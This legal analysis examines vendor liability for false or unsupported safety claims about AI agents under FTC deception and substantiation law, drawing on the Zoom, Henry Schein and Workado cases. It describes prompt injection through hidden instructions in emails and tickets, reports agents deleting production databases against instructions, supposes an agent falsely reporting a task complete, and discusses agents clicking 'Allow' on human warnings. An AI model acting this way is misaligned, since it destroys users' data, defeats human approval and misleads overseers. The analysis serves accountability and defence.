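# Legal liability for overstated safety features in autonomous AI agent products

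## What agent vendors promise and which laws apply

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as running code or making payments, without a person approving each step. Vendors commonly say their agents run in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), ask for approval before risky actions, or block harmful instructions. When such a statement is false, or the safeguard it describes fails, several bodies of law can require the vendor to pay or change its conduct. Most of them predate AI agents, including the ban on deceptive business practices, contract law, negligence and product liability. The discussion here mainly covers US law, but EU law differs in important ways, especially on product liability.

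### Agents, guardrails and the companies behind them

Researchers disagree about exactly what separates an agent from ordinary software. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, applied four working tests. A product had to make consequential decisions without continuous input from its user, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own (requests to outside programs, such as a search engine or a database), have write access to a computer, and handle vague instructions across different tasks. Write access matters most for liability because it lets an agent delete a file or send money directly, whereas a chatbot usually does harm through a person who acts on its output.

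Several companies are often involved in one agent. The developer trains the model, the vendor sells the agent product, and the deployer is the business or person that puts it into use. Anthropic is both developer and vendor of its Claude agents, but most vendors in the Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so many of them make promises about how another company's model will behave. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes agent security as a responsibility shared by developers, deployers, tool providers and users. This division is a sensible way to organise engineering work, but it does not settle who pays when something goes wrong.

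A guardrail is any measure, inside the model or around it, meant to stop an agent from taking harmful or unauthorised actions. The three main kinds are training, filters and monitors, and permission limits. All three appear in Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, a help page for an agent that works with a user's files, browser and apps.

Training changes the model itself. Much of it targets prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as white text in an email telling the agent to forward confidential messages. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes planting such commands in simulated web pages and rewarding the model for recognising and refusing them.

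Filters and monitors are separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out. Anthropic runs classifiers over untrusted content to flag likely prompt injections, and in some modes a further check reviews each action before it runs. Many of these checkers are trained models too, and they make mistakes.

Permission limits restrict what an agent can reach, whatever the model produces. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes a product that controls which actions an agent may take, using a gateway outside the agent's code. In June 2026, AWS added content filters at the same gateway. A vendor can therefore sell fixed permission rules and fallible content filters as one safety feature, which makes it harder for a buyer to tell what kind of protection the product offers.

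The distinction matters because the best-known US cases on false security claims concern encryption, which is only partly like a guardrail. A company that offers end-to-end encrypted calls either holds the decryption keys or does not, and the Federal Trade Commission's case against Zoom depended on a fact of that kind. Permission limits are almost as clear-cut. If an agent's login allows it only to read a database, no instruction will let it delete the database through that login. Training and filters work only some of the time, and how often depends on who is attacking and how hard they try.

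Anthropic's own figures show how much a reported attack success rate can vary. In November 2025 the company reported a 1% rate for its browser agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, and wrote that this "still represents meaningful risk". It later built a harder test from attacks supplied by professional red-teamers (people who try to break a system in order to improve it). *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that 16.7% of attacks on the harder test succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards of November 2025. The company had also changed the model's reasoning settings and its grading method, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Among newer models with current safeguards, no attack on the harder test succeeded against Claude Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5.

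### Four kinds of claim

An architecture claim is a statement that something is built in or impossible, and it is either true or false. Replit, whose agent builds and runs apps for customers, makes one in its documentation: "Agent is not able to modify the production database." A production database holds a working business's live data, as opposed to test data. The agent reads live data through a read-only copy, so the claim rests on a permission limit. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the agent had earlier wiped the live data of software executive Jason Lemkin despite clear instructions, and that Replit then separated development and production databases for all new apps.

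Replit's agent currently cannot write to live data directly, but its work can still lead to the loss of live data if a customer approves the wrong change. When a customer publishes an app, Replit applies to the production database any structural changes the agent made to the development database, including deleted tables and columns. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the customer's approval.

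Such gaps are common enough that a vendor's claim that its agent "cannot" do something is worth checking. Anthropic promises that Cowork requires explicit permission before it permanently deletes files, but the same page later warns that this protection does not cover computer use, the mode in which the agent clicks and types on the user's screen. For its Chrome extension, Anthropic lists actions that Claude "cannot take", including making purchases and permanently deleting files. "Cannot" here could refer to a permission limit or a trained refusal, but it would be literally accurate only for a permission limit.

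Sometimes the documentation is wrong. The documentation for Cursor, a coding tool, said that a protection setting would apply to file deletions. In a support forum thread titled *Agents deleting files outside workspace without confirmation*, a reply from the company confirmed that deletions ignored the setting. Cursor later fixed the bug, but until then the architecture claim was false, probably unintentionally.

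A rate claim states how often a safeguard works. CrowdStrike's *Secure AI agents at runtime* advertises "99%" detection of prompt attacks for a product that guards other companies' agents, and a footnote attributes the figure to internal benchmark testing. In an older announcement, AWS promised to filter harmful content "with up to 88% accuracy", which gives a maximum but no minimum. A seller must already have evidence for a factual claim about performance when it makes the claim. This requirement, called substantiation, is usually the legal issue for a rate claim.

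Buyers can rarely compare vendors' attack-resistance figures. VentureBeat set OpenAI's published score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 beside a 31.5% figure from Anthropic. OpenAI's score measures robustness to known attacks on one surface, and higher is better. Anthropic's figure is the share of attempts by an adaptive attacker that succeeded across 129 browser environments, and lower is better. Google and Meta include no such number in their model documentation.

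A process claim concerns what the vendor did to check its product, such as "independently tested". The automation company UiPath announced in *AIUC-1 certification* that the audit firm Schellman had examined its policies and controls, and that outside testers had run its agents through more than 2,000 risk scenarios. AIUC-1 is a security and reliability standard for AI agents. UiPath's claim is true if the audit and tests took place, and the company doesn't say how many scenarios its agents passed. Process claims also tend to become claims about results. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent, presents the same certificate as "independent validation" that its AI systems are "safe, resilient, and enterprise-ready". Because this wording describes the product, a court could treat it as a product claim.

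A slogan is a general expression of virtue, such as "safety-first". Marketing copy often mixes slogans with claims about process. For example, UiPath describes its agents as "trusted by design, validated by experts", where the first half is a slogan and the second half is a process claim. Courts use the term "puffery" for praise that is too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on, and puffery does not support a lawsuit. A vendor that describes its product's safety more precisely exposes itself to more liability if the description is wrong.

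### How much evidence vendors publish

Vendors publish little evidence for these claims. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents, including guardrails, sandboxing, safety evaluations, third-party testing and known incidents. They found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries. Vendors disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and the researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23. Only four products (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had a formal safety and evaluation document, called a system card, that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying model.

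Business buyers get less safety information than consumers do. In the Index, 66% of the safety entries for enterprise workflow agents were blank, compared with 44% for chat products. Seven of the 13 enterprise vendors described guardrails that customers could set up themselves but documented no sandboxing or containment. Across the whole Index, nine agents had documented sandboxing and nine had no documented guardrails. Leon Staufer, the Index's lead author, said in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that developers publish frameworks that "sound reassuring" but little of the evidence needed to understand the risks.

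The researchers based these counts on public documents up to the end of 2025 and did not test the agents. They invited corrections, but only four of the 30 companies sent substantive comments. A vendor with a blank entry may therefore have done good testing that it keeps private or shows only to large customers. A blank entry does not prove a legal breach either, since substantiation requires a seller to hold evidence but not necessarily to publish it. As a result, a buyer often cannot check a safety claim before signing, and learns whether it was true only after an incident or in a lawsuit.

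### The legal routes

The US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit considers it unsettled who is legally responsible for an agent's actions. Cases pending against OpenAI may clarify parts of the question. The firm expects courts to apply existing doctrines. Five routes to liability matter most for safety claims.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive and unfair practices. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the purchase. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh, so the unfairness rule can apply even to a vendor that promised nothing. A customer can also sue over a vendor's promise, for breach of warranty if the promise was a term of the contract or for misrepresentation if it was a false statement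 that led the customer to sign. A vendor is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and this harms someone to whom it owed that care. Product liability law makes a seller responsible for a defective product, such as an agent designed without an approval step for dangerous actions or sold without an adequate warning.

Only the Commission can enforce Section 5, and its cases often end in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company for years and carries penalties if the company breaks it. An injured customer has to rely on the other routes. If the customer sues in negligence or product liability, the economic loss rule may apply, which usually prevents claimants from recovering purely financial losses.

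There is also a dispute over how much fault a claimant should have to prove. Under strict liability, claimants do not have to show a lack of care. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo thinks US courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Without it, claimants would have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards while norms of reasonable practice are still forming. In the EU, a product liability directive due to take effect in December 2026 will make it easier for people to seek compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

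Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. Vendors can also shift risk by contract, and Anthropic tells Cowork users that they "remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude". But as Frankfurt Kurnit points out, how a vendor and a business customer divide risk between them does not bind consumers or regulators.

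### A hypothetical case

We can compare these routes by applying them to one invented case. A vendor with 1,000 business customers claims that its agent "cannot delete production data without human approval", "blocks 99.9% of harmful instructions" and is "safety-first". Someone sends one of the customers a support ticket with a hidden instruction to delete that customer's production database. The agent reads the ticket and deletes the database without human approval. The customer loses $2 million, but its contract caps damages at 12 months' fees, which is $60,000.

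The vendor and the figures are fictional, but accidents of this type have happened. One was the Replit deletion. In another, reported by Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, a Cursor agent erased a company's database in nine seconds.

The deletion contradicts the vendor's approval claim, because a single deletion without approval makes "cannot" false. It does not disprove the 99.9% claim, which allows for one failure in every thousand harmful instructions. If each of the 1,000 customers received one such instruction, and each instruction had an independent 0.1% chance of getting through, the probability of at least one getting through would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The customer would need the vendor's test data to challenge the claimed rate. The third claim, "safety-first," contains almost nothing a court could test.

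If the cap holds, the customer recovers at most 3% of its loss and bears at least $1.94 million itself. A claim that avoids the cap could recover up to 33 times as much as one that does not.

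## False encryption claims and the law of deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against the vendor in the hypothetical case without waiting for a customer to sue, and the damages cap in the customer's contract would not bind the FTC. In the closest past cases, it accused Henry Schein Practice Solutions, which sells software to dentists, and the video-calling company Zoom of advertising better encryption than their products had. It settled with Henry Schein in 2016 and completed a settlement with Zoom in 2021. The FTC did not have to show that anyone had stolen a patient's file or listened in on a call.

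### The deception test

The FTC (1983) explained the deception test in a policy statement that it still relies on. To be deceptive, a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and must be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers buy or how they use a product.

A representation can be express or implied. An express claim states something outright, as in "cannot delete production data without human approval", and its words establish its meaning. An implied claim is a message buyers take from an advertisement as a whole. A vendor that writes "runs in a sandbox" beside a picture of a locked vault may imply that the agent cannot touch anything outside the sandbox. The FTC can often identify an implied claim from the advertisement alone, but sometimes it needs outside evidence of how consumers understood the advertisement.

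Omissions are harder to judge. A seller does not have to disclose every fact that would help a buyer, but it must disclose a fact if buyers would otherwise be misled by its other statements or by their own reasonable expectations of the product.

The FTC asks how a reasonable consumer would understand a claim, so a misreading by a few gullible people doesn't make it deceptive. For example, a US baker can sell "Danish pastry" even though a few people may think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. When a seller aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. If reasonable buyers could read the claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Accurate details further down the page may not correct a false headline, and fine print often doesn't, because many people read only the headline.

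Materiality is usually easy to show for a safety claim, because the FTC presumes that express claims are material and treats claims about safety or a product's central characteristics in much the same way.

The test for deception does not include intent, so a company that sincerely believes a false claim can still break the law. Fair (2019), an FTC attorney, explained in an outline of advertising law that the FTC does not have to prove actual injury. It also does not have to find a particular consumer who was fooled, or weigh the harm against the product's benefits as it must in an unfairness case. The FTC can therefore act on a false safety claim before the safeguard has failed.

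The FTC rarely pursues puffery, although it once rejected that defence from a company that called a television antenna an "electronic miracle". Alongside the company's other exaggerated claims, the phrase would have made buyers more likely to believe that the antenna was better than others. The FTC is also slower to bring cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily evaluate, since a seller who lies about those will lose repeat customers. Agent guardrails are harder to evaluate, because a customer can see whether an agent finishes its tasks but usually cannot see how it would respond to an attack.

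### What Zoom claimed and what it did

From at least June 2016, Zoom told users that they could secure all their meetings with end-to-end encryption. With this method, only the people on a call hold the keys that decrypt it, so even the service provider cannot listen. In *Zoom Video Communications, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2020), the FTC alleged that Zoom's servers kept keys that could have given the company access to its customers' meetings. FTC staff added in a post for businesses that some of those servers were in China. According to the IAPP (2020), an association of privacy professionals, Zoom did offer real end-to-end encryption when a customer hosted the call on its own server, but the claim was false because it covered all meetings.

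Zoom also advertised a 256-bit encryption key but used a 128-bit key. A 256-bit key has 2^128 times as many possible values, but nobody can search through all the 128-bit keys either, so the shorter key probably gave an eavesdropper no practical help. The FTC still made the false claim about key length a separate count. An agent vendor therefore shouldn't assume that a false technical claim is harmless because the weaker safeguard is still quite good.

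A third count concerned recordings. Zoom told paying customers that it would move recorded meetings into secure, encrypted storage once a meeting ended, but the FTC alleged that Zoom left some recordings unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days.

The last two counts concerned software called ZoomOpener. Apple had changed its Safari browser to ask users for confirmation before a link could open an outside app. In July 2018 Zoom responded with an update that secretly installed ZoomOpener, a small web server, on 3.8 million users' Macs. The server bypassed Apple's confirmation box, so clicking a link could put someone straight into a meeting with the camera on. It stayed on the computer after the user deleted Zoom, and it could reinstall the app. Apple removed it in July 2019. The FTC charged Zoom with unfairness for bypassing the safeguard without replacing it, and with deception for describing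 the update as "minor bug fixes".

Agent vendors could easily repeat the ZoomOpener conduct. Zoom saved its users a click by bypassing a human approval step that another company had built. An agent that operates a browser can do the same by clicking "Allow" on a warning intended for a person. Vendors also have a commercial reason to reduce their own approval prompts, because prompts slow the agent down. A vendor that reduced these prompts in an update and told customers only about bug fixes would be open to the same deception charge as Zoom.

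The complaint also quoted vaguer language from Zoom, including that it takes "security seriously". The law firm Goodwin (2020) advised companies to be careful with such phrases, since a regulator can call them misleading if flaws turn up later. But none of the five counts depended on a slogan alone. The hypothetical vendor's "safety-first" slogan could still strengthen the overall impression that a false approval claim creates.

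### The two settlements compared

Zoom settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars it from misrepresenting its security features, "expressly or by implication". It also had to set up a security programme within 60 days, scan its systems for vulnerabilities every quarter, and test its safeguards at least once a year. Its security staff must review each software update before release and check whether it bypasses a security feature in a third party's browser or operating system. Zoom can release an update that does so only if the staff find no material risk to users' information or the company adds protection to offset that risk.

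An FTC-approved outside assessor examines the programme every two years for 20 years. The assessor must identify the evidence behind each finding and cannot rely mainly on what Zoom's managers say. A senior manager must also certify compliance every year. The order was quite valuable as an engineering requirement, at least on paper.

The FTC's settlement with Zoom did not require the company to offer paying customers refunds, release them from contracts, or even tell them that its encryption claims had been false. Two of the five commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, voted against it for this reason. Zoom had about 600,000 paying customers in July 2019, and Slaughter noted that about 88% of them were small businesses with ten or fewer employees. Chopra also objected that the FTC had made no finding of fault, which makes it harder for customers to bring their own claims.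 Slaughter thought the lack of redress made the settlement a weaker deterrent, and she also wanted the order to require a privacy programme.

The three commissioners in the majority replied that winning the extra relief would probably take long litigation, and that a court was unlikely to grant it on these facts. They preferred to protect Zoom's hundreds of millions of users quickly. They saw no need to notify customers, because the conduct had been widely publicised and people could learn more from the FTC's press release and educational material.

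Henry Schein advertised that the encryption in its Dentrix G5 software, which stored patients' records, would help dentists meet data protection rules. The FTC (2016) alleged that the product used a simpler form of data masking that fell short of the industry standard. Schein made the encryption claims for two years, although it allegedly knew about the weaker protection. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Dental Practice Software Provider Settles with FTC Over Deceptive Encryption Claims* (2016) reports that the database supplier had told Schein what kind of protection the product used, and FDAnews' *Software Provider Settles FTC Charges on Data Encryption* (2016) dates Schein's knowledge to 2010.

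| | Henry Schein | Zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised feature | Industry-standard encryption | End-to-end, 256-bit encryption |
| Alleged reality | Weaker data masking | Keys on Zoom's servers; 128-bit key |
| Payment | $250,000, to the FTC | None |
| Notice to customers | Yes, to all who bought during the period | None |
| Security programme with outside assessments | None announced | Yes, for 20 years |
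| Maximum penalty for each later violation, as announced | $16,000 | $43,280 |
| Final vote | 3–0 | 3–2 |

Schein's alleged knowledge may explain why it paid and Zoom did not, but company size clearly does not explain the difference. The notice probably helped dentists more than the payment, none of which Schein had to give them. A dentist who learns that patient records lack standard encryption can add protection or switch products. Similarly, a business that learns its agent can delete live data without approval can change the agent's login the same day.

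It is hard to tell how much the Zoom order itself improved security. The Intercept, a news site, exposed the encryption claim in spring 2020, and Zoom later began introducing end-to-end encryption for all users, according to MediaPost's *FTC Finalizes Zoom Settlement, Despite Acting Chair's Dissent*. New York's attorney general had reached a security agreement with Zoom in May 2020, six months before the FTC announced its own. Chopra doubted that the FTC's terms added much beyond monitoring and paperwork. He also noted that the FTC had accused Facebook of major violations of an earlier order while an outside assessor, PwC, was supposedly checking its compliance.

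### Penalties and the limit on recovering money

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It first obtains an order, and the company risks civil penalties only if it then violates that order. If the hypothetical vendor were already under an order and repeated the false approval claim to its 1,000 customers, a court that counted each customer as one violation could impose a penalty of up to $43.28 million at the 2020 rate.

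The FTC used to have a simpler way to recover money for customers. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act allows it to ask a federal court for an injunction, and for decades courts also ordered companies in these cases to pay refunds or give up their profits. In AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021), a case about a payday lending business, the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) does not authorise such payments. The decision came three months after the FTC completed the Zoom settlement. Chopra had noted in his dissent from that settlement that the courts were scrutinising this power.

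The FTC still has slower ways to get money from a company. Under Section 19 of the Act, it can win a final order in its own administrative process and then sue for refunds or damages, but it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It can also seek money from a company that breaks a specific FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices. Chopra wanted the agency to write such a rule for data protection, but it has none for claims about AI guardrails. A company can still agree to pay in a settlement, although it has less reason to do so when the FTC would struggle to win the money in court.

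A vendor's knowledge therefore affects what it may have to pay, but not whether it is liable. If the hypothetical vendor's engineers had reported that the agent could delete data without asking, and the marketing team kept the claim, the vendor would be in a position like Schein's. If nobody at the company had noticed the problem, the FTC could still make it correct the claim but would have a weak case for refunds. This gives a careless vendor some reason not to look hard for faults in its guardrails, and a later order requiring testing would only partly correct that.

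States also ban deceptive business practices, and many state attorneys general can seek civil penalties for a first violation. California's unfair competition law, for example, has long allowed up to $2,500 per violation. The hypothetical vendor could owe as much as $2.5 million if a court counted one violation per customer and all of its customers fell under California law. Chopra argued that the FTC could have worked with the states to get money from Zoom. For an agent vendor with no previous order against it, a state attorney general may be a greater financial threat than the FTC.

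### Why "cannot" resembles an encryption claim

The hypothetical vendor wrote that its agent "cannot delete production data without human approval". This is an express claim about safety, so the FTC would presume it was material. Selling to businesses would not protect the vendor, since Schein sold to dental practices and most of Zoom's paying customers were small companies. The remaining issues are whether the claim was false and how a reasonable customer would have understood it.

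Zoom's encryption claim was false because Zoom held the keys and could have decrypted its customers' meetings, whether or not it ever did. For an agent, the equivalent fact is what its login permits. Suppose the vendor gave the agent a login that could delete production data, and relied on training and written instructions to make it ask first. Even if the agent asked every time for a year, the vendor's claim would have been false from the day it was published, because the agent could have deleted the data without asking. The deletion in the hypothetical case is good evidence that the claim was false, but the FTC could have proved this earlier from the agent's permissions and code.

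The word "cannot" can be deceptive even if some customers read it as "is very unlikely to", because the FTC needs only one reasonable reading that is false. The vendor would probably reply that its customers read it that way because they know that software has bugs and AI models make mistakes. But a technically skilled buyer may be especially likely to think that "cannot" describes a permission limit, since such limits are common and engineers use the word this way. A line in the terms of service that the agent "may make mistakes" would be unlikely to help, because fine print rarely corrects a false headline.

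The comparison with encryption is weaker in two respects. First, the FTC relied on a commonly accepted definition of end-to-end encryption in its case against Zoom, but "human approval" has no such definition. If an employee clicked "always allow" last week and the agent deletes a database today, the vendor can argue that a human approved the deletion. The FTC would have to show that reasonable customers expected to approve each one. Second, Zoom chose where to keep its keys, whereas a vendor may build a real permission limit that fails because of a coding error, as happened with Cursor's protection against file deletions. The vendor's claim is false while the bug lasts, and the law does not require intent, but the FTC can choose its cases and would have less reason to pursue a vendor that quickly fixed the bug and corrected its documentation.

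No court has decided whether this reasoning applies to an AI product. Both encryption cases ended in settlements, which bind only the companies that signed them. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, found that none of the FTC's consumer protection cases on AI appeared to have produced a decision on the merits either. The deception test is well established, and a false claim that a product "cannot" do something fits it closely. How judges would treat harder cases, such as the "always allow" example, is much less certain.

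### Safeguards that the vendor does not disclose

Deception law may also apply to guardrails that a vendor never mentions. On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement about companies that change how their AI systems behave in ways customers don't expect. The statement is mainly about ideology. The FTC (2026) said companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort outputs to pursue undisclosed ideological objectives, and cited Colorado's AI law as an example of a state law that appears to push them to do so. In December 2025, President Trump had ordered the agency to address state laws of this kind.

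The FTC reasons that companies advertise AI systems as tools that solve the user's problem, so consumers reasonably expect the systems to aim at accurate and useful answers. A company that secretly aims at something else therefore misleads them. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) quotes the central sentence, which covers companies that steer outputs "toward unexpected objectives" and away from those that users set or reasonably expect. Covington's lawyers explain on Inside Privacy (2026) that the FTC would generally not treat ordinary AI errors this way. A company could avoid liability by disclosing its objectives prominently, but not by putting them in its terms of service.

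"Unexpected objectives" is broad enough to include some guardrails. Suppose a customer tells an agent to delete 500 old records. A hidden safeguard stops the agent after 100, and the agent reports that it has finished. The customer believes the other 400 records are gone when they are not, because the vendor gave the agent an aim the customer did not know about. An agent that stops at 100 and explains that it needs approval to continue does not create this problem. The FTC might be able to challenge the hidden safeguard under its 1983 test anyway, since a buyer would want to know that the agent leaves some tasks unfinished without telling anyone.

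Most guardrails probably carry little risk under the proposal, because vendors advertise them. The FTC quoted Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", and a customer who reads that should expect the model to have aims besides accuracy. But it is unclear which guardrails do carry risk. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) points to undefined terms in the proposal and to the need for general-purpose AI to balance accuracy with safety and security. A cautious vendor could disclose its safeguards more fully, which would help customers, or weaken those that someone might call a distortion.

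Three advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, argued in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that the FTC's proposal violates the First Amendment by making a government agency the judge of which AI outputs are accurate. They also argued that companies have no neutral model to return to, because developers must make choices about values to turn a trained model into a useful product. In their view, the FTC's earlier AI cases properly concerned false claims about what a product could do, whereas the proposal would let the agency dictate how companies design their models. The National Consumer Law Center objected in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the FTC was treating the removal of bias as a form of deception.

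These objections do not extend to false claims about guardrails. The three advocacy groups agree that the FTC can police what AI companies say about security. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) likewise accepts that Section 5 is well suited to express AI claims that can be proven false, though it criticises other parts of the proposal as a departure from the FTC's usual approach. The dispute is about whether general marketing creates an implied promise of accuracy, and whether a hidden objective breaks that promise. The groups pointed out that the FTC cited no survey or complaint data on what consumers expect, which is a serious weakness in a theory that depends on those expectations.

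The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal at the end of August 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Even a final version would not have the force of law. Policy statements are normally an agency's least binding form of guidance, according to the law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026). A court would still have to decide whether a hidden safeguard misled anyone.

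## Claims about how well an AI safeguard works

The hypothetical vendor also claims that its agent "blocks 99.9% of harmful instructions". Without substantiation, this claim could be illegal even if it is true. The FTC has enforced the substantiation requirement against several AI companies since 2024. None of the cases below concerned an agent's guardrails, but some involved very similar claims.

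### The reasonable basis requirement

The requirement comes from Pfizer, a 1972 FTC decision about the company's advertised claim that its sunburn treatment would anaesthetise nerves in the skin. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, the FTC decided that a company needs a "reasonable basis" before making such a claim. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note, quotes the FTC's warning that an unsupported claim breaks Section 5 even if the product works as advertised.

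The FTC reasoned in a 1984 policy statement that buyers assume a seller has grounds for an objective claim, and would rely on the claim less if they knew the seller had none. A seller with no evidence therefore misleads buyers about having grounds for the claim, even if the claim is true.

To decide how much evidence a seller needs for a claim, the FTC considers the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field think reasonable. For a guardrail, most of these factors favour a demanding standard. A customer that relies on a false claim can lose its data, and a vendor can run thousands of automated attacks for far less than a drug company spends on a clinical trial. Expert opinion is the least certain factor, because AI security researchers have no settled way of measuring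 guardrails.

A seller that mentions specific evidence must have at least that evidence. CrowdStrike, for example, needs an internal benchmark result that supports its "99%" detection figure.

Evidence gathered later doesn't undo the violation. If the hypothetical vendor published its 99.9% figure without testing, it would still have broken the law even if tests after the deletion showed that the figure was right. But the FTC says that bringing a case is often inappropriate when later evidence proves a claim true, and it may seek a narrower order if it does bring a case.

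The FTC would have an easier case than a customer trying to prove the 99.9% figure false, because it can challenge the vendor's substantiation instead. It can privately ask what evidence the vendor had when it published the claim, and if the vendor had none, the FTC does not need to test the agent. A private security certificate such as AIUC-1 may not help the vendor much, because the FTC does not automatically accept the approval of industry self-regulation groups and would probably treat the certificate the same way.

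### The AI cases

The closest case to a claim about a guardrail's success rate involved Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway had trained the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT. Workado relied on the students' results for academic text and did not test the model on the kind of text its customers submitted, even though it sold the tool mainly for marketing copy and other ordinary writing. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written text.

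The FTC's press release gave the tool's accuracy rate as 53%, but 53.2% is the share of AI texts that the tool caught. Accuracy is the share of all texts, human and AI, that it classified correctly. The difference matters even more for guardrails, because harmful instructions are usually rare. If one instruction in 1,000 is harmful, a filter that never blocks anything is 99.9% accurate.

Many agent vendors build on another company's model, so they could repeat Workado's mistake. The model's developer publishes results from its own tests, run with its own settings. Adding tools and permissions may change how often attacks succeed, so a vendor that does this shouldn't advertise the developer's figure without testing its own product.

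Evolv sold AI-powered weapons scanners that were in use at more than 800 schools. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials increased the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. Agent vendors face the same trade-off between missed threats and false alarms. A guardrail could stop all harmful instructions by blocking every instruction, so a buyer needs to know how often it blocks legitimate work as well as how often it blocks harmful instructions.

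IntelliVision sold facial recognition software with a feature meant to reject pictures of faces, and claimed that the software "cannot be fooled by a photo or video image". The FTC's *Complaint* alleged that IntelliVision's testing was insufficient for such an unqualified claim, not that anyone had fooled the software. Vendors should be careful about writing "cannot" when they describe a trained safeguard, because no finite number of tests can show that it never fails.

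Texas brought a similar case against Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarised hospital patients' conditions for medical staff. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. The state's attorney general found that its accuracy claims were likely inaccurate, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its rate accurately. It had used an independently developed severity scale and noted that the industry had no common one. A company can lower its reported rate of severe errors by classing fewer errors as severe, and an agent vendor can likewise improve its figures by classing fewer instructions as "harmful".

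Air AI is the only one of these companies that sold agents. It advertised conversational AI that would replace sales staff, and charged $25,000 to $100,000 for a licence to resell it. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), the FTC called the software "glitchy" and alleged that the company had taken about $19 million from customers. Three weeks earlier, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) had suggested that the FTC might target claims about agentic AI. But this case was mostly about false promises of earnings and refunds, so it offers little guidance on what evidence an agent vendor needs to support a performance claim.

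### What the settlements require

All five cases led to settlements, with different conditions for future claims.

| Company | Claims covered | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Workado | How well a product detects AI-generated content | Have competent and reliable evidence every time it makes the claim |
| Evolv | Weapons detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs, testing and other important features | Have competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim |
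| IntelliVision | Accuracy, bias and detection of fake faces | Have competent and reliable testing |
| Pieces | Any metric describing its AI's outputs | Explain what the metric means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim |
| Air AI (proposed order) | Any product or service, and earnings | Make no misrepresentations, and have adequate evidence for earnings claims |

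Evidence is "competent and reliable" if qualified people produced it objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. This standard is sensible, but it will be harder to apply to guardrails until the people who evaluate them agree on methods.

The FTC's order against Workado is the most useful guide for an agent vendor. The 20-year order requires the company to keep its test data, records of how it avoided overlap between training and test data, records of why the test data suit the product's expected uses, and any evidence that contradicts its claims. The FTC's order against Evolv, set out in the *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), covers claims that a product name implies, so a similar order against an agent vendor could cover a name like "SafeAgent".

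WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) explains that the settlement lets Pieces hire an auditor instead of disclosing how it calculated a metric. A hospital would then have to trust the auditor without seeing the method. Pieces must also disclose known or reasonably knowable limitations and misuses of its products, which may help customers more than a precise error rate would.

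These settlements did little for customers who had already bought the products. Workado had to email its subscribers about the case, and Pieces paid nothing. Evolv had to let some schools cancel their contracts. Holyoak (2024), an FTC commissioner, supported the case against Evolv but opposed this requirement. Air AI's proposed order includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC agreed to suspend all but $50,000 of it because the company and its operators could not pay.

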